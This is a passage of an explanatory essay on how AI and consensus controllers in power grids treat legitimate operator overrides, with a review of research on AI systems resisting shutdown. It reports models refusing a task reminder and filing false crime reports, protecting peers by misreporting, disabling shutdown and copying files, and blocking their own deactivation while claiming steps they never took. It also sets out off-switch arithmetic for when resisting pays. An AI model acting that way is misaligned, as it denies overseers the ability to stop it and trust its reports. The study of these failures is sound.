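Here $R_i[k]$ contains the controller itself and the neighbours whose values it kept at step $k$, and the weights $w_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1.

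Suppose a controller has a voltage setting of 50.00 kilovolts and its four neighbours report 49.98, 50.01, 50.02 and 48.50. With $F = 1$, it drops the highest value above its own, 50.02, and the lowest value below its own, 48.50. With equal weights, the new setting is

$$\frac{50.00 + 49.98 + 50.01}{3} \approx 49.997.$$

Averaging all five values would have given 49.702, so the rule removed nearly all of the strange value's effect. It also discarded 50.02, which was reasonable.

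The rule may miss some false values, but it limits the harm they do. If a false value above the controller's own gets through, the controller must have dropped $F$ values at least as high. At most $F$ neighbours are misbehaving, and one of them sent the value that got through, so at least one of the dropped values came from an honest neighbour. The false value therefore lies between the controller's own value and that neighbour's.

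Reaching agreement also requires enough connections. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of controllers, at least one group has a member with $r$ or more neighbours outside the group. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) states that W-MSR brings all the normal controllers to agreement if the network is $(2F+1)$-robust and no controller has more than $F$ misbehaving neighbours. Five controllers that are all connected to each other are 3-robust, which is enough for $F = 1$, because one of any two separate groups has at most two members, and each of those has at least three neighbours outside the group.

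The same work describes a well-connected network that never reaches agreement. It consists of two groups, one starting at the value $a$ and the other at $b$, and each controller has a neighbour in the opposite group. Each controller drops that neighbour's value as extreme, so no value ever changes, even though no controller is misbehaving. In neighbouring infrastructure, each company's controllers may have many links to each other and only a few across the boundary, so the rule could discard the information that the companies need to exchange.

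### What the rule does to an override

The value of 48.50 in the example is 3% below 50.00. An operator might have chosen it deliberately, since lowering the voltage slightly can reduce demand during a shortage. The rule discards extreme values regardless of their cause, so it rejects the operator's setting just as it would a value from an attacker or a broken meter, and it does so at every step while the operator keeps that setting.

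Ordinary averaging has the opposite problem, because one fixed controller can pull all the others toward its value. If one controller is fixed at 48.50, the other four start at 50.00, and all five are connected, the gap shrinks by a fifth at each step. After ten steps it falls from 1.50 to about 0.16, so the group has nearly adopted the operator's setting. An intruder could lower the group's value in the same way. W-MSR prevents both the operator and the intruder from doing this.

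The definitions in this research make no exception for legitimate overrides. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) calls a robot non-cooperative if it shares values that it didn't compute with the consensus algorithm. A robot that shares a value typed in by an operator meets that definition. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) defines safety as staying within an interval determined by the normal agents' starting values. If the other four start between 49.98 and 50.02 and that range is the interval, moving the group to 48.50 is a safety failure whoever ordered it. Better tuning wouldn't remove the conflict with overrides, because the conflict is part of the guarantee.

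The rule only stops the other controllers from following the overridden one, without forcing that one back to 50.00. Not following is harmless if the operator meant to change only one unit. But if the operator wanted to lower the voltage across the whole area, the other controllers will keep their higher setting and partly undo the change.

Two simultaneous overrides can get past the filter. If the neighbour at 49.98 also moves to 48.50, the controller drops only one of the two low values, and its new setting is about 49.50. But two compromised controllers could shift the setting in the same way. The filter depends on how many neighbours report a value, which is a poor guide to whether anyone was authorised to set it.

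W-MSR also requires someone to choose $F$. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) lists the need to estimate the number of malicious agents as a limitation of the method. A cautiously high $F$ can make a controller discard too many of its neighbours' values. With $F = 2$, the controller in the example would drop all four and use only its own.

### Ways to let a legitimate change through

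*Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) addresses part of this problem by giving conditions under which a network running W-MSR will follow designated leaders to any value, including one outside the starting range. Under those conditions, a control centre could move the whole group to 48.50 by changing the leaders' value.

One leader isn't enough, because each follower still drops up to $F$ extreme values on each side. At least $F + 1$ neighbours have to send a follower the new value before the follower uses any of them. *Reaching Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Networks via Multi-Hop Relays* (2024) extends the idea to networks whose links change over time. Its followers also receive values relayed through intermediate controllers, and they discard extreme values when a small enough set of controllers could account for all of them. The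 relays can help a legitimate change spread when a follower has few direct links to the leaders.

This works for an override made through the leaders. It doesn't help an operator who takes over one ordinary controller in an emergency, because the others still receive a single extreme value. Other researchers have studied networks in which some nodes are trusted by the rest. An override sent through a trusted node might be accepted, but the group then depends on nobody having compromised that node. That brings back the questions about stolen keys and malicious insiders, which averaging can't resolve.

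*Distributed Resilient Secondary Control for Microgrids with Attention-based Weights* (2024) applies resilient consensus to power systems. Secondary control is the slower layer that returns a microgrid's voltage and frequency to their targets after the local controllers have reacted. The method is meant for microgrids in which a large share of the controllers misbehave, and it builds on a literature that includes the leader-follower work. A company that adopted such a method would need to find out how it responds when an operator deliberately holds one unit away from the target.

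*Resilient Average Consensus* proposes detecting misbehaviour and compensating for it, which could be worse for overrides than discarding values. If the other controllers discard an overridden unit's values, they ignore the operator. Compensation is meant to cancel the influence a misbehaving unit has already had, so if the detector mistook an override for misbehaviour, the group would work against the override.

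### Official guidance on AI control

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). It recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless there is a human in the loop. It advises particular caution with AI that directly influences control, "as problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

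The agencies suggest that a person step in at certain points rather than approve every command. Where an AI system is actively changing control logic, the points they suggest are safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state. For a neighbouring controller, a breaker that opens without explanation would be a natural point. The controller could make the adjustments that physical limits require and let an operator decide whether to disconnect.

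CISA and its partners also want every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that returns it to traditional automation or manual control. Companies should decide in advance which thresholds trigger the switch, and their safety and incident procedures should include ways to bypass or replace the AI system. This failsafe is close to the local control option, provided the AI system doesn't resist being switched off. The fallback also has to work without the neighbour's data, because conventional automation that still reads a falsified voltage from across the boundary isn't much safer than the AI system it replaced.

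Two recommendations from the agencies would make overrides easier to recognise. The first is that logs identify the AI system separately from ordinary users and machines, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's. The second is that operators know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. An operator who knows that nearly all alarms are false is less likely to disconnect a neighbour because of one.

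The principles are for companies that install AI in their own plants. They warn that AI can increase the risk of cascading failures by coupling actions more tightly, but they don't cover what one company's AI controller should do when another company's controller behaves strangely.

Few companies seem to be moving towards automatic responses. For *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), the SANS Institute asked 330 professionals which technologies they had newly deployed or significantly expanded in the past year. Tools that automate the response to OT security incidents came last, at 12%. The figure excludes companies that already had such tools and had not significantly expanded them, and the survey doesn't show whether the others held back because of cost or because they feared blocking something legitimate.

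### How long people could run a plant by hand

Falling back to manual control helps only if somebody can operate the plant that way. In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey, only 15% of respondents said they could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could continue safe production for that long without central control (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

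The other 85% would not necessarily have to stop, since 34% of respondents said they were partially capable and 40% didn't know. The "don't know" answers are perhaps more worrying, because they suggest that many companies have never tried. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, notes that seven vendors sponsored the survey and that several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. The answers are also the respondents' own estimates.

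Senior executives were more confident. In a separate, smaller survey, SANS asked them what would happen if attackers fully compromised the company's office systems. All who answered expected production to continue, 62% of them temporarily on manual controls. As Hinton points out, the two groups answered different questions, which may explain part of the gap. But the executives also reported that only 58% of their incident exercises require attendance from plant managers and frontline operators, who would have to run the plant.

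An earlier SANS survey was more reassuring, finding in 2023 that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. The two results are compatible, because a plan may work for an afternoon and still fail on the third day, when the people who know the manual procedures need to sleep. In the 2026 survey, 68% said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

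Staff who rely heavily on AI may also lose the ability to run equipment without it. CISA and its partners warn of this risk and recommend training to maintain manual skills. Operators at plants like Fadhili now intervene far less often, so they have to practise deliberately.

The figure of 48 hours of manual operation matters after a confirmed attack, when the affected company may run by hand for days, not during a two-minute wait for a phone call. The company's operators will change settings at irregular times, skip the usual data messages and respond more slowly than the software did. A neighbouring controller that learned normal behaviour from the software may treat every hour of this legitimate override as another deviation.

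## When an AI system treats human oversight as a threat

Suppose operators in the neighbouring area switch off an AI controller that has been making bad decisions, and run the area by hand. The AI controller on this side of the boundary reports an intrusion and works against their settings. It may have mistaken the operators for attackers, since manual operation and many attacks both look irregular. Or it may tend to resist people who stop AI systems, in which case it would have done the same even if it had recognised the operators.

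A controller may report a legitimate override as an intrusion because it mistakes the override for an attack or because it tends to resist human oversight. The report would look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A work order or a phone call can correct a mistake, but it does little about resistance, because the controller already knows that the people it is working against are legitimate. Researchers have studied the tendency to resist far more closely than the mistake, and almost all of the systems they studied were language models doing office work.

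### Agents that mistook ordinary events for crimes

The best-documented mistake of this kind involved a charge of two dollars. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had language models run a simulated vending-machine business. Each model started with $500, paid a fixed fee of $2 a day, and ordered stock from suppliers by email. In the shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, things went wrong in stages:

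1. The model assumed that its orders had arrived when they were still on the way, so its attempts to restock the machine failed.
2. It wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the business, and announced by email that it was closing down.
3. The simulation carried on and charged the next daily fee. The model reported this to the FBI as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime".
4. The test program sent its standard reminder to continue with the task. The model refused, and later listed such attempts as unauthorised access under US computer-crime law.

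The reminder was the closest thing in the simulation to a supervisor's instruction, and the model had come to treat it as part of the attack. Its reasoning was not absurd, because a fee charged to a closed business would be improper, but its record that the business had closed was wrong. A grid controller could make a similar error. If its records showed that a maintenance job had ended at noon but the crew was still working at one, every command the crew gave after noon would look unauthorised.

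In another run, the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of taking its money and sending nothing. The goods had arrived after the model's only stock check, so a second check would have shown them. The model eventually demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50 and gave the supplier one second to pay.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model only five times and did not count false accusations, so these episodes show that the mistake can happen but not how often. They also show that good average performance doesn't rule it out, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, and current ones may well make this mistake much less often. The newer experiments below don't test this, because they measure how models respond to being stopped, not how often they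 mistake a legitimate act for a crime.

### Models that protect other models

Peer-preservation is when a model, without being told to, acts to stop another model from being shut down or deleted. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers, and found the behaviour in all of them.

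In the set-up that Kahn (2026) describes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, the model under test worked for a fictional AI company, where it either evaluated the performance of another model (the peer) or managed the files that contained the peer. If it did the job faithfully, the company would shut the peer down. Nobody asked it to prevent that. Material it came across during the task included information about its past dealings with the peer.

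The models misreported the peer's performance, disabled shutdown mechanisms, behaved well only when they expected monitoring, or copied the peer's files to another server. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly instead, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal is much less dangerous than a false report because an operator can see it and work around it. A refusal would still be a problem in a control room if the operator needed the controller's help within seconds.

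Potter and colleagues also varied the relationship between the models. In the record, a cooperative peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 and an uncooperative one had 2.1. The models protected even uncooperative peers to some degree, but they protected cooperative ones more. This is a concern for coupled infrastructure, because two controllers that have balanced the same boundary for years would have an excellent record of cooperation. If one of them were a language model with this tendency, it would be most protective of its neighbour when an operator's decision to switch the neighbour off came as a surprise.

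The highest rates come from specific combinations of model, peer and behaviour, and rates elsewhere can be far lower. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a friendly peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's files in up to 97%. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, measured the same four behaviours in OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, and averaged the rates over cooperative, neutral and uncooperative peers. The four rates added up to between 15% and 18% at each stage of the model's training, an average of about 4% per behaviour.

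The replication repeated the main experiments on five of the original models. It confirmed that models favour peers, and that they mostly favour cooperative ones more, but it did not confirm the size of the effect. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the published ones, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues re-ran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged set-up, they could not reproduce their published figures either, possibly because Google had altered the model. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made GPT-5.2 less so. A company therefore can't rely on a published table for its own controller's rate, even if the table includes its model.

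In the most informative added test, the peer was a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. The models protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI system. Loyalty among AI systems is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the result suggests that the models were reluctant to do serious harm to anyone they had worked with. That motive is more sympathetic, but an operator who has to stop a malfunctioning controller still gets a false report.

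Confusion also doesn't explain much of the behaviour, at least in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In 99% of the transcripts in which it misbehaved, the conflict with its instructions appeared in its written reasoning, along with a justification for going ahead. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because an AI classifier produced it and written reasoning doesn't always match what drives a model's actions.

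A peer can also make a model more protective of itself. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when it was alone and 31% when it knew of a peer. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports even larger increases in a separate experiment, from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. At least one of the four models Yang tested complied fully. If the effect carries over to controllers, one that shows no resistance when tested alone could show some after it is connected to a neighbour.

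### Newer models and decisions about themselves

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SURVAIVAL*, tested 15 models, including several released since the peer-preservation experiments. In each of their 142 scenarios, a simulated person gave an AI agent a decision about itself. In one, a hospital pharmacy agent discovered that its own dose checks were faulty and had to file the safety report that would get it deactivated. Zhang and colleagues counted it as self-preservation whenever the agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, but made no claim about whether the agent intended to survive.

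The agents did this in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, and in 70% of those cases the person never got the outcome they needed. The rate depended heavily on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed self-preservation in 64% of runs and Gemini 4 Argon in 4%, so newer models are clearly not all worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%, while Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company, had one of the lowest rates.

In 43% of Claude Haiku 5.5's cases, the model handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues counted this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, but in a control room, asking the operator before doing something drastic is often the right response. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar overall rate but acted covertly in 55% of its cases, which is far harder to excuse.

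Agents resisted most often, in 69% of runs, when the decision was whether to give up access or computing power. This is probably the closest match to an operator withdrawing a controller's right to send commands. However, agents blocked the outcome in 24% of runs when they faced permanent deletion, but in only 12% when they faced a restricted mode. Most overrides resemble the restricted mode because the operator takes control only temporarily.

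Agents also blocked a step more often when the person needed their cooperation. In cases of self-preservation where the agent had to carry out the step itself, it blocked the step 82% of the time, usually by agreeing and then never acting. Where the step would happen unless the agent interfered, it blocked the step in fewer than half of such cases. This supports overrides that take effect without the controller's help, such as a manual kill switch or a breaker that a technician can open by hand.

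Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios in which the agent faced the same decision but the loss fell on someone or something else. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent acted against the change.

| Decision | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts to train a deception detector | The detector will monitor the agent: 21% | It will monitor another agent or a person: 7% |
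| Take a knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's deletion: 24% | The score changes nothing: 5% |
| Delete the agent's own memory | It holds a free clinic's only notes: 54% | It holds no such notes: 10% |
| Choose services to cut | An ordinary tool would go: 64% | The agent would go: 51% |

In the first two pairs, the agents resisted more when they themselves stood to lose. In the third, they were mostly protecting the clinic. The difference in the third pair could be chance, but the pair still shows that agents will defend an ordinary tool when no survival is at stake. An AI controller may therefore resist an operator because it expects customers to lose power. It might be right about that, and the operator might also know something it doesn't.

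Reading an agent's messages is a poor way to detect self-preservation, because words and actions matched in only 43% of cases. In 35%, the agent promised to take a step and never did, and in another 9% it claimed to have taken one it hadn't. A neighbouring control room that receives the message "returning to manual control" should check that the equipment has actually changed.

### Whether the experiments exaggerate

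Sceptics argue that many of these results come from badly worded instructions. In one of the best-known experiments, the research group Palisade gave models a task and then warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in that experiment and attributed its resistance to shutdown to a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over the task.

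That explanation doesn't cover every model. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite explicit instructions not to. Both results can be true, because an instruction not to interfere still leaves the model to weigh it against the task, whereas Google DeepMind told the model which of the two took priority. Schlatter and colleagues also found that small changes in wording and position made a large difference. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules.

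A reader commenting on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* offered an intuition that would explain both results. Developers train reasoning models on automatically graded tasks, and the models may keep behaving as if a hidden grader will mark them for finishing. If that's right, a controller trained on a score such as energy saved might likewise resist an override because it lowers the score.

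Google DeepMind researchers went further in March 2026, finding, according to Kahn, that earlier cases of blackmail and sabotage stemmed largely from prompts that stressed how important the goal was. Without such language, which businesses almost never use, the risk of a model scheming to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. But Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts didn't contain any. Her team also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied a peer's files when it ran inside the software that companies use to build real agents, though the scenario was still invented.

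Models may also play along with a scenario because they recognise it as a test. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, two models noted in their reasoning that nearly every scenario was probably a test, and still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of runs. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68% to 60%. Awareness of the test therefore probably isn't the main cause, but these results don't show how the same models would behave if they believed the situation was real.

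The 26.4% is not an estimate of everyday behaviour either, because Zhang and colleagues wrote their basic scenarios with eight pressures towards self-preservation all set high. The simulated person also said nothing more after handing over the decision, whereas a real operator would notice that nothing had happened and ask again.

There is little evidence from real use. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had not seen Claude engage in what it calls agentic misalignment, such as blackmail by a model acting like a malicious insider, in deployment. The same article cited a study of 180,000 transcripts by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found 698 cases in which AI systems went against their users' intentions or acted deceptively or covertly, or about one for every 260 transcripts. That count covers far more than resistance to being stopped. The replication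 of the peer-preservation work cites a later incident in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had built an unsanctioned message board and took unauthorised actions to help each other. This happened on real systems, although helping a peer isn't the same as preventing its shutdown.

The sceptics are probably right that rates near 100% are weak evidence about ordinary use. They are less convincing if they claim that goal-heavy prompts explain all of the behaviour, because it also appeared in the peer-preservation experiments, which didn't use such prompts.

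### From office work to physical equipment

In these experiments on resisting shutdown, the models graded work, managed files and answered messages, but none controlled physical equipment. The closest control-room test is *NRT-Bench* (2026), in which an attacker sends hostile messages to a team of language models operating a simulated plant. It doesn't test whether the team resists a legitimate operator.

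Most controllers that run equipment today are also different from these models. A program that sets the speed of air blowers in a wastewater plant doesn't read documents about its neighbours, and has no command that could stop a manager from switching it off. The findings matter more for agents that read logs, write reports and choose among many tools, which companies are only beginning to try in the energy industry. Such an agent could do harm without touching a breaker, just by advising the control room that a neighbour's override looks like an intrusion.

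The tendency could be weaker in a physical setting, because operators routinely override controllers and then give control back, so the controller has little at stake. But it could also be stronger, because cutting off a controller may leave a hospital without power, and the experiment with the clinic's notes suggests that harm to other people is one of the things most likely to make a model resist.

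### The off-switch game

A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve that goal while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

In their game, a robot has a plan whose value to a human is $U$. The robot wants to maximise that value but is unsure what it is. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off (which has a value of 0), or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows a plan of value $U$. The robot's gain from letting the human decide is

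$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

The first term is the expected value of leaving the decision to the human, and the second is the best the robot can do alone. If the human always allows good plans and stops bad ones, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the plan is good or bad.

Suppose, with invented values, that an AI controller plans to reroute power. It estimates an 80% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 20% chance that the plan is harmful and worth −30. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If a faultless operator decides, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The controller therefore gains 6 by its own standards if it leaves the operator's off switch alone, even with no rule forcing it to obey.

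The result depends on the controller treating the operator's decision as information about the plan. If it treats the decision as a random event, the gain disappears. An operator who blocked half of all plans at random would reduce the expected value from 2 to 1, so the controller would do better to bypass the switch. Many methods for detecting deviations treat an override this way, as just another disturbance, and so do the consensus rules that discard any extreme value regardless of who set it. A controller built on either would have no reason to learn anything from a person's intervention.

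### Operators who err and impostors

Real operators make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They represent an imperfect human by

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes, and mistakes are more likely when little is at stake. With $\beta$ at 10, the operator blocks the good plan 27% of the time and allows the harmful one 5% of the time. Leaving the decision to this operator is still worth about 5.6 to the controller in the example, well above the 2 from acting alone.

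The conclusion reverses if the controller's estimate of the chance that the plan is good rises to 99%. Acting alone is then worth 9.6, and letting the same operator decide is worth only 7.2. The operator is no less reliable than before, but by the controller's estimate, most of the operator's interventions would now be mistakes.

Later work confirms the importance of uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot will defer so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful. In a control room, it would constantly ask for permission, and the operators would probably start approving everything.

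The game doesn't include impostors, but its arithmetic can be extended to cover them. Let $q$ be the probability that the person at the switch is an attacker who always makes the worse choice, and suppose that a genuine operator never errs. For a controller that is 80% sure of its plan, letting the person decide has an expected value of $8 - 14q$, which beats acting alone as long as $q$ is below 43%. For a controller that is 99% sure, the expected value is $9.9 - 10.2q$, and the limit falls to about 3%. Even a slight suspicion of an impostor can therefore make resisting the better choice by a confident controller's own calculation, and warnings about stolen credentials, however justified, can create that suspicion.

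This makes overconfidence very harmful. Suppose $q$ is 5%. If the controller's 99% confidence is accurate, resisting gains it about 0.2 on average. If the true figure is 80%, resisting loses 5.3, about 25 times as much. The controller can't easily check its confidence, and an attempt to stop it is some evidence that the confidence was misplaced. With these figures, it should let the person decide unless it is more than about 96% sure that the 99% figure is accurate.

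Neighbouring controllers complicate the game further. The game has one human and one robot, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the addition of a second human for later work. An operator who overrides a neighbouring controller is judging that controller's plan and may know nothing about this one's. The override is good evidence that something was wrong with the neighbour's settings, but much weaker evidence that this controller should change its own.

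### Deferring to anyone who claims authority

A controller that never resists overrides has the opposite weakness, because an attacker only has to sound like an operator. Requiring proof of authority helps, but someone with a stolen key can still provide it.

How much proof a controller should require also depends on what the person is asking for. An impostor who can only make it hand over to conventional automation does limited harm if that automation is safe, but one who can give it new commands may be able to damage equipment. A company could therefore reasonably let a controller accept a request to stop on weaker proof than it requires for a new set-point. Stopping isn't always harmless, though. In the game, switching off has a value of zero, but a controller that is holding up the voltage during a disturbance may cause a blackout if it stops abruptly.

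Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people a company assigns to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and decide not to use its output or to override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Under the article, they should also remain aware of the human tendency to rely too much on automatic output, which matters when the output is a warning that a colleague's command is an attack.

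The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A controller that only saves energy may fall outside that list. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to allow human oversight, and Article 15 requires them to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter how they work. A provider therefore has to build a system that accepts overrides from authorised people while resisting interference from anyone else, but Article 14 doesn't specify how the system should tell them apart.

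Article 14 also requires only that the people assigned to oversee a system be able to intervene in it, which leaves out operators at a neighbouring company. A controller could meet every requirement of Article 14, stopping the instant its own operators pressed the button, and still treat a neighbouring operator's override as an attack.
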